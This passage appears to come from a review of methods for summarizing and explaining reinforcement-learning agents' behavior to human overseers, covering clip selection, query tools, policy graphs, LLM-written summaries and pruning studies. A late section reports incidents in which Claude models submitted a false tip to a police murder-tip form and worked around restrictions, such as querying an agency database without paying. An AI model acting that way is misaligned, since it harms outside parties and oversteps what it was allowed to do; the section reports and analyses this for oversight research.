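Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for abnormal moments in the record of what a single agent has done. They define several kinds of potentially interesting situation:

- Frequent and infrequent situations are the states that the agent visited most and least often.
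- Certain and uncertain executions are states in which it nearly always did the same thing, or spread its choices evenly. The measure is the entropy of its past actions divided by the highest entropy possible, so it runs from 0 to 1.
- Maxima are states that the agent values at least as highly as every state it has known to follow them. Minima are states that it values no more highly than any of those.
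- Sequences are likely paths from a minimum to a maximum, which show the agent getting out of difficulty.

Sequeira and Gervasio also define contradictions, states in which the agent's values for its actions are out of proportion to the actions' immediate rewards. Of the cases they define, these come closest to what would surprise a viewer. A robot that accepts a small penalty for delay to let a trolley pass might be an example. They propose to derive foils automatically from contradictions, but did not include contradictions in their user study. The proposal also assumes that observers expect agents to pursue immediate reward, whereas the nurse's expectation about the lift comes from her experience of other robots.

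The study analyzed answers from 77 people who watched three agents play Frogger and thought the players were human. One agent was well tuned, one detected cars from so far away that it became overcautious, and one had learned to avoid water so strongly that it never reached the far bank. People rated how likely each player was to reach advanced levels and how much help it needed. The table shows how far their ratings of the three agents, taken together, differed from the agents' actual relative performance, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference).

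| Clips in the summary | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Four frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Four infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two frequent, two infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Four minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Two maxima, two minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each of the six single-moment kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

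People who saw only rare situations had a very poor idea of how far the agents could get, and people who saw only common ones could not see how much help the agents needed. People who saw a mixture judged both well. This fits the theory that abnormality is relative to a norm, since viewers who see only exceptions have nothing to compare them with.

More variety did not help further. The summary with one clip of each kind did badly on the first question and left people less confident than any other summary. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the mixture confused viewers. They add that half its clips showed rare or uncertain moments, which would make agents look worse than they were. A single sequence did much better, perhaps because it showed continuous behavior.

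No summary explained what was wrong with the agent that avoided water. It never jumped, so it never drowned, but cars killed it, usually when it moved back from the strip of grass beside the river. People thought it needed equal practice everywhere. A clip can show an agent standing on the grass, but viewers have to work out that it is avoiding the river.

### A viewer who may take over

Some viewers have to decide whether to let an agent carry on. Menkes and colleagues describe a person who can take control for *h* steps at a cost *c*, which might stand for the effort or the interruption. Their set-up implies a definition of importance relative to that decision. Taking over in state *s* is worthwhile if

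V_takeover(*s*) − V_agent(*s*) > *c*

where V_takeover is the expected reward if the person acts for *h* steps and then hands back control, and V_agent is the expected reward if she leaves the agent alone. With a cost of 1, a competent nurse should take over from the misjudging robot at the top of the stairs, where she would gain 19.2. She should leave it alone at the ramp, unless the patients there matter to her in ways the reward doesn't capture. The most surprising decision on the route may therefore call for no action at all.

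Menkes and colleagues do not select states by this formula, since it requires knowing how well the person and the agent would each do. They propose three substitutes, two of which use groups of neural networks to estimate the agent's Q-values. One group learns from all the recorded runs and another only from the runs in a candidate summary. Disagreement within a group indicates uncertainty, so one score is the average of

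Var(estimates from the summary) / Var(estimates from all runs)

over situations outside the summary. A low score is better. The idea is that complex situations leave even the well-informed group uncertain, so a good summary should include them. Another score is the squared difference between the two groups' average estimates. The remaining score is the one from their experiment on taking control, which rates a summary by how well a classifier trained on it predicts the agent's actions. They left experiments on the other two to future work. A genetic algorithm searches for the best summary by repeatedly combining runs from the better candidates.

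None of the three scores includes the cost *c* or the person's own ability, so a learner and a professional driver would get the same summary of a self-driving car, although they should take over in different places. The uncertainty score has another weakness, since networks trained on a few similar runs may all give the same wrong output.

### Letting viewers ask

A designer can avoid guessing what viewers want by letting them search for it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that finds clips of an agent that match a viewer's description. The viewer uses menus to specify how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. She can then refine her query based on what she sees.

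The tool translates each query into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Take a request for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car, stops being behind one at some point, and finishes in lane 4:

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F(¬behind) ∧ FG(lane 4)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". The tool searches a library of recorded runs, reading each record forwards to find where a match ends and then backwards to find where it begins. The search takes about a fifth of a second. The nurse could use such a tool to ask for every clip that starts at the foot of the ramp and ends on the upper floor.

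Forty people without training in logic tried to match queries to videos and to written descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly. Most errors came from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip or from confusing "behind" with "in front of".

In a second study, 13 graduate students tried to find a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash into other vehicles. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS. Each student saw two videos of the fault, guessed the trigger, and then used their tool to check the guess. Amitai and colleagues scored the guesses from 0 to 3.

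| | Average score before checking | Average score after checking | Exactly right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

Students with ASQ-IT improved, and one reached the right answer after first guessing that the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic. Three of the five with HIGHLIGHTS replaced a correct guess with a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't find the clips they needed to rule anything out. But the groups are very small, and the paper's first author interviewed every student during the task. The results justify a larger study. They concern debugging, where people already know that something is wrong.

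### What viewers fail to ask

A manager who doesn't know that a robot might drive down the stairs won't search for that behavior. Queries therefore work worst for situations that nobody thought to worry about, which are where an agent is most dangerous. The menus narrow the search further by limiting viewers to features that an expert chose in advance. Participants wanted to ask about speed, distance and emergency vehicles, but the menus did not cover them. In early trials, Amitai and colleagues let people type whatever they liked, but many requests were too vague to search for, such as one for a frog that "takes time before jumping on a log".

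An empty result can also mislead. One student tried to set the car a challenge, hoping to see it fail, and the interviewer had to explain that the tool only finds clips in which the described events happened. If the nurse asks for clips of the robot in the lift and gets none, she can't tell whether the robot avoids the lift or the lift was out of order during the recorded runs.

Selection by expectation can answer part of this objection, because people have expectations about many things they would never ask about. The manager expects the robot to turn at the stairs even if she has never thought about it, so a system that knew her expectations could report the exception without being asked. A disagreement summary can do the same without knowing anything about her, if the second robot handles stairs correctly. But if both robots make the same mistake, the summary leaves it out because they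 agree.

The other worry is that a summary fitted to viewers' expectations will confirm them. This is a problem for a search tool, because people may look only for cases that support their guess, but not for a score that favors surprises. One of the eight students who used ASQ-IT became more confident in a partly correct answer, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. Another student, who suspected that the trigger was being above another car in lane 2, avoided this by also searching for clips of the car above another in other lanes and clips of it in lane 2 without a car below. A tool could offer such counterexamples instead of relying on users to think of them.

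Amitai and colleagues suggest that people begin with HIGHLIGHTS and then use queries to investigate what they notice. This would give newcomers some initial expectations and might raise new suspicions. It would not help the manager whose robot misjudges the stairs, because HIGHLIGHTS would leave the staircase out of the first clips.

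## Describing patterns instead of picking moments

A hospital manager who has watched two clips of the delivery robot, one of it turning left at the junction and one of it turning right at the top of the stairs, still has to guess what rule it follows. It might turn whenever a corridor ends, alternate between left and right, or steer away from drops, and the clips fit all three rules. She would learn more from one sentence saying that the robot drives straight along corridors, turns left at the junction, turns aside at the top of the stairs, and takes the ramp instead of the lift. That sentence covers all 20 steps of the run, which no pair of clips can do.

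Every method of choosing state-action pairs leaves viewers to generalize from a handful of moments, although the designer has thousands on record. Viewers often generalize badly, as Huang and colleagues' driving study showed. A written description can use words such as "usually" or "in nine runs out of ten" to correct the false impression that clips give of how often a behavior occurs.

Researchers who summarize documents distinguish between extractive summaries, which copy passages from the original, and abstractive ones, which put its content into new words. *From Actions to Words* applies this distinction to policies, where a set of clips is extractive and a statement of the agent's habits is abstractive.

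### Graphs of grouped states

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced the abstract policy graph, an abstractive summary in the form of a diagram. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action and has a similar expected future reward. Each arrow gives the probability that the agent moves from one group to another in its next step.

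Their algorithm starts by sorting recorded states by the agent's action. Within each group, it then looks for yes-or-no features that affect V, the agent's estimate of the total reward to come. The importance of a feature is

|*q*₁ − *q*₀| × √(*p*₁ × *p*₀)

where *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the average V of the group's states with and without the feature, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of the group that those states make up. The algorithm splits a group in two on the most important feature and repeats this until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold. Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest gap in Q-value between the best and second-best action in any state.

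For the delivery robot that gap is 0.1, at the ramp. The junction and the staircase each form their own group, because the robot turns left only at one and right only at the other. The remaining group holds 17 corridor states, each worth 9.0, and the ramp, worth 8.5. Being at the ramp has an importance of 0.5 × √(1/18 × 17/18) ≈ 0.11, which is above 0.1, so the algorithm gives the ramp its own node. If the run had included 30 corridor steps instead of 17, the importance would have been about 0.09, and the algorithm would have left the ramp in the corridor group just because it was rarer.

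The graph also loses the order of the route. One of the 17 corridor steps leads to the stairs, so the graph shows a 1 in 17 chance of reaching them next from any corridor, even a corridor the robot enters after passing the stairs. Topin and Veloso accept this error to keep the graph simple.

They tested the method on simulated production tasks, in which an agent makes items that require other items. Increasing the number of items from 5 to 30 raises the number of possible states from 32 to over a billion, but the graph grew proportionally less than the number of items. With only 10% of the states to learn from, the method was over 93% accurate at identifying whether a feature mattered to the agent. Its predictions of actions several steps ahead became steadily less accurate when the task involved chance. These tests measure the accuracy and size of the graphs, not whether people understand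 them.

### Subgoals that every successful run passes

*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) summarizes a policy by its landmarks, which are facts that become true in every run that reaches the goal. The summary lists them in the order they have to occur. For someone catching a flight, the list might be the station, the shuttle stop, the airport, gate 10 and boarding. Being in a taxi is a landmark of a policy that always uses one, but not of the task, because there are other ways to reach the airport.

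To find landmarks without listing every possible run, Sreedharan and colleagues turn the policy into a simplified planning problem, in which actions can make facts true but never false. They then look for facts that every plan requires. They prove that any fact this method finds is a real landmark, though it may miss some. In one set of benchmark problems, the policies could reach 3,973 states on average but had only about six landmarks besides the start and the goal.

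They also asked people to choose the four facts, out of 13, that would best summarize a policy. The 41 people who passed a comprehension check chose landmarks 76% of the time, although only five or six of the 13 facts were landmarks. This suggests that people would put landmarks in a summary, but they didn't test whether reading a list of landmarks helps anyone understand a policy.

When nothing is random, every state on the route is a landmark, so a summary of the robot's run is the whole trace. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest starting with the task's landmarks in such cases. The definition also counts only runs that reach the goal, which is a problem for a supervisor. If a robot falls downstairs in one run out of ten, its landmarks describe only the other nine. The robot that always drives over the edge never reaches the goal, so the method can't summarize it.

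### Summaries written by a language model

Saulières lists nine works that replace a policy with a graph. One of them also describes each group of states in a sentence. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write the whole summary. They tested this method mainly in MiniGrid, where hand-written rules turned each step into a caption describing what the agent could see and what it did, such as "move forward". Their prompt contained the captions from 50 runs, a description of the task, and instructions to summarize the agent's policy concisely. They used GPT-4 Turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced.

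A language model may write something different each time, so Admoni and colleagues generated ten drafts. They used a second model to convert each draft *T*ᵢ into a list of numbers φ(*T*ᵢ), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then measured each draft's distance from the average *c* of all ten:

*d*ᵢ = ‖φ(*T*ᵢ) − *c*‖

They kept the fifth closest as a compromise, because they thought drafts near the average were more general and drafts far from it more specific. But this method favors typical drafts, which aren't necessarily correct. An error that appears in most of the drafts will probably survive, and a true observation that appears in only one may be lost.

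Some records are too long to fit in a single prompt. In Crafter, a survival game modeled on Minecraft, the model summarized each of five runs separately and then combined the results. If the summary of one run omits an unusual event, the final summary can't include it.

The output can reveal a strategy that a viewer would need many clips, and some luck, to discover. One MiniGrid agent had to unlock a door but could see only a three-by-three patch of squares. According to its summary, it followed the right-hand wall, moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning.

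### How the summaries compared with experts'

To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students with experience of training such agents. For each agent, three of them watched a video of about two minutes and wrote their own summaries under similar instructions. The researchers then split all the summaries into points and compared them, giving one mark for a match and half a mark for a partial match. Recall is the share of the experts' points that the model's summary covered. Precision is the share of the model's points that the experts accepted, including points they had not thought of.

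For six MiniGrid agents, recall averaged 0.81 and precision 0.82. *From Actions to Words*, the latest version of the paper (May 2026), adds two Crafter agents, and both averages rise to 0.84. It describes the scores as consistently above 0.8, although recall was only 0.69 for one agent and both scores were below 0.8 for another. The experts also noticed different things: for the agent with the lowest recall, the summary covered half of one expert's points and 92% of another's, so even a perfect summary could not have matched every expert.

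A precision of 0.84 means that the summaries lost about a sixth of the available marks, because experts rejected some points partly and others wholly. One summary included the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which all three experts who assessed that agent rejected. The agent receives a view of the nearby squares at every step, whatever it does, so it has no need to check anything. The claim sounds natural because a person in a maze would look around.

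### Preferred, but no better for identifying agents

The researchers then compared the written summaries with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version of HIGHLIGHTS that favors variety. The 192 participants first watched two minutes of an agent trying to unlock a door, then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on all eight scales, which included clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% preferred it overall. The comparison may have favored text because participants had already watched a long video of the agent and had less to gain from more video.

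In a second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to pick out the agent it described from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), and the small differences did not all favor the same kind of summary. Participants who read the text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

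The participants' comments suggest a reason for the mismatch. One found the text "objective" and their own reading of the clips subjective. Another had noticed the agent turning at odd places and wrote that "The summary explains why." But the language model was given only captions of what the agent did, with no access to the agent's network, so it could identify a habit but only guess at the reason. People may have preferred the text partly because they credited it with knowledge it didn't contain.

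Written explanations may be more useful for other tasks. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that its explanations of teams of agents significantly improved users' performance and satisfaction. Those explanations included both summaries of how the agents cooperated and answers to users' questions, so the summaries may not account for all of the improvement.

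### What a pattern leaves out

An accurate description of what an agent usually does can still omit what a supervisor most needs to know. According to its summary, the short-sighted agent found keys and doors efficiently and used them correctly. In tests, it failed to unlock the door in 23% of runs and took more than twice as many steps as an agent with a wider view. The experts accepted most of the summary, but they had watched only two minutes of video.

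The runs given to the language model may not include rare failures. If the delivery robot falls downstairs in one run out of 100, there is about a 60% chance that 50 recorded runs contain no fall. With five runs, as in Crafter, the chance is 95%. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that limits on how much a model can read at once may cause it to miss rare behaviors.

These methods all avoid choosing moments, but somebody still has to choose which aspects of each moment to record. If the captions describe the top of the stairs as a clear floor, the summary can't mention stairs, however good the language model is. Abstract policy graphs are limited in the same way by their list of yes-or-no features, and landmarks by the facts used to describe the task.

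False statements are harder to catch in text than in clips. A clip may be unrepresentative, but the events in it happened. A sentence such as "the robot always turns aside at the stairs" is a claim about every run, so confirming it means going back to the records that the summary was supposed to replace. Readers can't spot errors from the style either, because a language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) concludes that the more abstract and fluent an explanation becomes, the harder it is to assess whether it reflects the agent's behavior.

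Admoni has since worked on measuring how faithfully language models explain their own decisions. The method compares the parts of the input that influenced a decision with those that influenced the explanation. How well the two matched had little to do with whether the model answered correctly, and further training improved the match without making the answers worse. This doesn't directly solve the problem for policy summaries, in which one system describes another. The natural check there is to compare the description with the agent's recorded behavior.

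### Pairing each pattern with a clip

Admoni and colleagues propose accompanying each pattern with visual evidence from the agent's runs, such as a sequence of actions or a critical decision. They expect this to make the summaries easier to understand and perhaps to reduce the harm from invented claims, but they have not yet tested it.

If a summary had to include a clip matching each pattern it describes, it couldn't credit the agent with a habit the agent never shows, because there would be no footage of it. The clip would be less effective at preventing exaggeration, since one clip of the robot turning at the stairs fits both "always" and "half the time". A better summary would also give a count and show an exception. If the robot turned aside in 49 of 50 runs, the manager should see that figure and a clip of the other run. With many exceptions, the designer would again have to choose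 which to show, so written patterns reduce the problem of choosing moments but don't remove it.

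## Do most of an agent's decisions make no difference?

A summary can safely leave out thousands of decisions only if most of them hardly matter. Pouget and colleagues conjecture that only a small subset of a trained agent's decisions does better than a simple default action, and they call many policies "needlessly complex". They tested this by pruning policies in CartPole, MiniGrid and 23 Atari games. Their results support the conjecture fairly well if one counts distinct situations, but poorly if one counts every decision the agent makes during a run.

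### Counting states and counting steps

The share of states in which a pruned agent still chooses for itself can differ greatly from the share of steps. Suppose the delivery robot's default is Continue, and its route has 20 steps but only four states because all 17 corridor steps count as one state. If the pruned robot decides for itself only at the junction and the stairs, it does so in half of the states but on only 10% of the steps, and it still delivers the medicines. If it decides for itself only in corridors, it does so in a quarter of the states but on 85% of the steps.

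The table shows, for six of the environments, the smallest shares with which pruned policies regained 90% of the original performance. The first two columns of figures are for the main experiments, in which the default was to repeat the last action.

| Environment | States with the agent's own action | Steps with the agent's own action | Steps, if the default is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 61% |
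| Krull | 75% | 35% | not reported |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 96% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 95% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 76% | 72% |
| DemonAttack | 20% | 98% | 99% |

For Atari games, performance here means the gain over random play. In DemonAttack, random play averaged 91 points and the trained agent 133.5, so a pruned policy had to score about 129. It could reach that score using the agent's own actions in only a fifth of the states. But the agent spent nearly the whole game in those states, so it would be badly misleading to say that it "needs only 20% of its decisions".

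DemonAttack is not unusual. Pruned policies regained 90% of performance in 19 of the 25 environments. To do so, they needed the agent's own actions in a median of 40% of states but 88% of steps. The default took over most of the steps only in CartPole, Krull and Pong. Pruned policies regained just half of the performance in 23 environments, and still needed the agent's own actions in a median of 63% of steps.

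By this measure, the ranking did not help in BattleZone, Phoenix or Seaquest, where restoring states in random order required no more of the agent's own steps than restoring them in order of importance.

Pouget and colleagues write in their introduction that pruned policies perform about as well as the originals while taking the default action in most states, "often 90%" of them. When pruned policies are required to reach 90% of the original's performance, only Breakout fits that description.

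The share of states also depends partly on how the researchers group them. For the same agent in Breakout, they tried a second grouping based only on the positions of the ball and the paddle. The share of states that the agent needed rose from 10% to 40%, while the share of steps fell from 54% to 41%. The share of steps is therefore the better guide to how much of a trace a summary can drop, while the share of states is more useful for judging how many kinds of situation a viewer would have to learn.

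Krull shows the opposite pattern to DemonAttack, with many important states that take up little of the game. McNamee and Chockler explain that this happens when a ranking puts rare states near the top because they matter a great deal if the agent reaches them. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its method simplifies a decision-tree policy by removing the branches that the agent uses least, on the assumption that these matter least. Some rarely used branches turned out to be crucial for a high reward, so the method checks the reward after each round of cuts and accepts only those that keep it above a minimum. How often a decision comes up is thus a poor measure of how much it matters, and shortening a trace by deleting rare events could remove important decisions.

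### What the failures and the default conceal

In six games, including Boxing and Alien, the pruned policies never regained 90% of performance. These games are poor evidence for or against the claim that most decisions make no difference, because a pruned agent takes the default action in any state that the test runs missed. In Boxing, the test runs missed most of the states the pruned agent met, so it regained only 30% of its performance even with every ranked state restored. Pouget and colleagues note that they could instead have let the agent follow its original policy in those states.

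The successes are also hard to interpret, because repeating the last action is often what the agent would have done anyway, as in the robot's corridors. Those cases don't show whether the decision mattered. The random default in the table's last column is a harsher test. Pouget and colleagues tried it in 19 environments, and pruned policies regained 90% of performance in 12. In each of those, the agent had to make more than 60% of its own decisions. In CartPole, the best case for the conjecture, that share rose from 22% with the repeat default to 61% with the random one.

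This test may be too harsh, because the random action for a state is fixed for the whole run. An agent that draws a bad action for a common state will repeat it every time the state recurs. But the results suggest that for many of the decisions that looked unnecessary, carrying on was good enough, which is a weaker claim than that any action would do.

McNamee and Chockler also used a random default in their lava mazes, and found that reward rose steadily as they restored more of the top-ranked decisions. Their causal ranking did about as well as fault localization, so decisions differ in importance under two different formulas, at least in small mazes. Neither result shows what share of decisions matters for agents in general.

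Some later work starts from the conjecture. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, for example, aims to find "a few crucial states" in each run. Its detector scores every frame of a video by how much it contributes to the predicted reward, so the number of crucial states depends partly on the chosen cutoff score.

### A language-model agent that searches the web

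Language-model agents take fewer, larger steps than game-playing agents, and each step may be a whole search query or a paragraph of notes. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer factual questions with a search engine and a browser. In one example, the agent is asked where the husband of the writer Ruth Scurr graduated. It searches for the husband's university and reads that Scurr was married to the political theorist John Dunn. It then searches for Dunn's education, reads the results, opens a page about him, reads that he studied at King's College, Cambridge, and answers.

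Shen and colleagues define the criticality of a state as

C(*s*) = std[R(*s*, *a*′)], with *a*′ drawn from π(·|*s*)

They return the agent to state *s* and let it choose an action again several times. After each choice, the agent finishes the run by always taking its most likely action. R is the reward for the final answer, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much that reward varies between runs.

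They applied this to 294 states from 70 randomly chosen questions. In more than half of the states, choosing again made almost no difference to the reward. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and a value above 0.4 means that the agent succeeds in 20% to 80% of its attempts from that state.

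Ten percent of 294 is about 29 states, so more than half of the 70 questions can't have had one such state. For those runs, a summary meant to show a critical step would have nothing to show. States where the agent was about to search or open a page tended to be more critical than states where it was about to read or answer, and the first few states tended to be more critical than later ones. Neither tendency was strong enough to identify the critical states without testing them.

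This may be weaker support for the conjecture than it looks, because the test draws its alternatives from the agent's own policy. A robot that always turns right at the top of the stairs will turn right every time a tester reruns the decision, so the decision gets a criticality of zero, although driving straight on would be a disaster. A low score can mean that the decision doesn't matter, that the agent reliably makes the same choice, or that the question was so easy or so hard that the agent would have given the same answer whatever it did at that point.

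That explains an apparent contradiction with Huang and colleagues, who call a state critical if the agent's choice there has low entropy. Shen and colleagues found that critical states had significantly higher entropy than the others (p = 0.002), and they use entropy as a substitute for the full test because it takes less computation. Huang and colleagues wanted states where most actions would be bad, and trained their agent to vary its behavior wherever variety was harmless. Shen and colleagues wanted states where the agent gives similar probabilities to options that lead to different results. A supervisor might want to see both kinds of state, but a method designed to find one will tend to miss the other.

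Shen and colleagues applied their finding in a training method called CARL. The usual method, GRPO, compares whole runs and gives every step in a run the same credit or blame. CARL tries several alternative actions, mainly at high-entropy states, and learns only from those actions. With runs of up to 32 actions, CARL learned from an average of 32 actions per question, compared with 115 for GRPO, and a judging model accepted 61.9% of its answers, compared with 59.7% for GRPO. In a separate comparison with shorter runs, putting the other actions back into training lowered the share of accepted answers from 60.5% to 59.4%.

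A learner can evidently ignore most steps, but the training results don't show that the agent could have done without them, because it still took those steps in every run. The models were also small by current standards, at three to seven billion parameters, and the criticality test covered only about four states per question. Agents that work for hours on software may have a very different distribution of critical decisions.

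### Replacing one decision and replacing many

Shen and colleagues changed one decision at a time. Suppose *f*(*M*) is the average reward when a tester replaces the agent's decisions in every state of a set *M*, and ∅ is the empty set, so that *f*(∅) is the reward of the original agent. Testing decisions singly gives

*f*(∅) − *f*({*s*})

for each state *s*. Whether the agent could do without all the low-scoring decisions is a question about *f*(∅) − *f*(*M*), where *M* contains every one of them. This difference can be large even if each of the single differences is close to zero.

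The robot loses only 0.2 if it makes a needless turn at one corridor step, because it corrects its heading at the next. If it turned left at all 17 corridor steps, it would go in circles and deliver nothing.

Chance can have the same effect. If replacing a step spoils a run one time in 50, no single step looks important. But if the risks are independent, replacing 17 such steps spoils about 29% of runs, and replacing 100 spoils about 87%. A search agent may also have backups, like the robot's two turnings to the same ward. For example, either of two queries might have found the page about John Dunn.

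Decisions can also interact so that each looks essential although the pair is unnecessary. Suppose the robot turns left out of its corridor to avoid a trolley, and later turns right to get back on course. If a tester replaces only one of the turns with Continue, the robot ends up in the wrong place. If the trolley has gone and the tester replaces both, the robot drives straight to the ward.

A Pac-Man example in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* shows that single-step measures can miss the combined importance of a series of decisions. When the agent's task was to hunt the ghost, the gaps between Q-values were largest in states where Pac-Man was already fairly close to it. The earlier steps of the chase scored lower, but an agent that took all of them at random would seldom get close enough to face the high-scoring decisions.

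Pruning is the more relevant test because it replaces many decisions at once. This may partly explain why its results are less favorable to the conjecture than those of Shen and colleagues, although the agents and the replacement actions also differ. Settling this question for search agents would require replacing all the low-criticality actions in a run together and checking whether the agent still found the answer.

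Levin and Chockler rank groups of states to find decisions that matter jointly. McNamee and Chockler leave the problem to future work, but suggest that algorithms for discovering causal structure might detect combinations of actions that contribute to the reward. With either approach, someone writing a summary still has a difficulty, because a group of 17 similar decisions may be essential even though no single one is worth a clip. For the robot, one clip of the corridor with a note that it stands for 17 steps would be enough.

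### Where good and bad agents differ

A person choosing between two agents needs to see the decisions that make one of them better, which are not necessarily the most important ones. For example, Pouget and colleagues' good and bad CartPole agents agreed on 80% of actions in the 10% of states ranked most important, but on only about 64% overall.

CartPole has only two actions, left and right, so two agents that moved at random would agree half of the time. The overall agreement of 64% is not far above that. If each state counts equally, the agents agreed on about 62% of actions in the lower-ranked 90% of states, and about 94% of their disagreements occurred in those states. A summary of five states drawn at random from the top tenth would have roughly a one in three chance of showing no difference between the agents.

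The two agents did, however, disagree a great deal in the 10% of states that came up most often. Beyond those, a state's frequency did little to predict whether they would agree. In this case, at least, a viewer comparing the agents might have learned more from common states than from critical ones.

The few disagreements in the top tenth could still account for most of the lost points. Counting disagreements doesn't rule this out, because it gives fatal and harmless errors equal weight. To test this directly, one could replace the bad agent's actions with the good agent's in the top tenth of states and measure how many of the lost points it recovers.

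There is some reason to think it would not recover completely. The good agent needed its own actions in 31% of states to keep 90% of its reward, so a good deal depends on states below the top tenth. Also, a low rank means only that the default action, repeating the last one, is good enough in that state. The bad agent instead takes its own action there, which may be worse, and many small errors like this could add up and make the pole fall.

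### Harm outside the measured objective

In all these experiments, a decision matters if it changes the reward or the correctness of an answer. A decision that harms somebody without changing either gets a low score, however serious the harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of action that the company's Claude models took on real websites and servers, including submitting a sensitive form when they should not have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) details one case. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

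Suppose a grader had scored that run by whether the model thought of a plausible task and completed it. Replacing the false tip with a search for the site's opening hours would not have changed the score, so a replacement test would have ranked the decision among those that make no difference. A longer summary would not have helped much, because steps that affected the score would have filled the extra space.

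The harm also could not be seen when the run ended. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been sent to spam and had never reached an investigator. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. A less strict spam filter might have let the tip through, and the score would have been the same.

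Other actions in the report would probably get high scores for the wrong reason. According to Fortune, Anthropic describes most of the behavior as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) mentions a model that queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. If the task depended on that data, replacing the query would make the run fail, so the ranking would put the query near the top as a decision that contributed to success. A viewer would then see the query, but would have to recognize for herself that the agent should not have made it.

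These cases show that harmful steps can occur outside the measured objective, but not how often they do. Rijo points out that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. Anthropic found most of the cases by searching transcripts for what its models had done to other people's systems. It looked first for incidents as severe as some it had already reported, and then for milder ones.

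A tester could make a ranking reflect the same concern by changing the pass condition. If a run passed only when the agent sent no false information to anyone outside the test, replacing the tip would turn a failure into a pass, and a ranking by size of effect would move the tip from the bottom of the list to the top. But the tester would have to think of that condition beforehand, and is unlikely to anticipate a police tip line when the task is to try out random webpages.

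## Do people judge an agent better from selected moments?

In most experiments on this question, people picked the better of two agents more often after watching clips selected by Q-values than after watching random ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Pac-Man. There is much less evidence that selected clips help people decide when to take over from an agent. People's confidence poorly predicted whether the clips had helped them.

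### Choosing a Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. They recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus of 10 cents for picking the higher scorer. The videos did not show the score. Participants compared all three pairs of agents using each of three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, five random clips, and the first five clips of a run.

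People chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with the opening clips (odds ratio 12.09) or the random ones (odds ratio 2.38). The odds are the chance of a right choice divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an odds ratio of 12.09 would raise the chance of a right choice from 50%, which is guessing, to 92%. An odds ratio of 2.38 would raise it from 70% to about 85%.

The advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of agents trained on 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir think that the two weaker agents were too alike to tell apart easily with any summary, while the weakest and the best differed so much that random clips were enough. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips across all three pairs, with an odds ratio of 3.06.

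The second experiment also tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version that favors variety. It improved on plain HIGHLIGHTS for the hardest pair, the two weaker agents, with an odds ratio of 4.2 (p = 0.007), but made no significant difference for the other pairs. Participants often explained their choice by saying they had seen a ghost catch the weaker agent. This group did worse with plain HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair than the first experiment's group had, which makes the improvement look larger, but the improvement remained significant when the researchers pooled both groups' HIGHLIGHTS results.

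Participants saw different random clips, but apparently all saw the same HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, so the results depend on a handful of videos. If another set of simulations had produced a summary without the clip of the weaker agent being caught, the hardest comparison might have turned out differently, however many people took part.

### Why opening footage misled people

Someone who watches an agent from the start until they run out of time sees roughly what the opening clips showed. These clips were especially misleading when participants compared the weakest agent with the best, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early on. One participant expected the best agent's game to end first because of its "risky turns".

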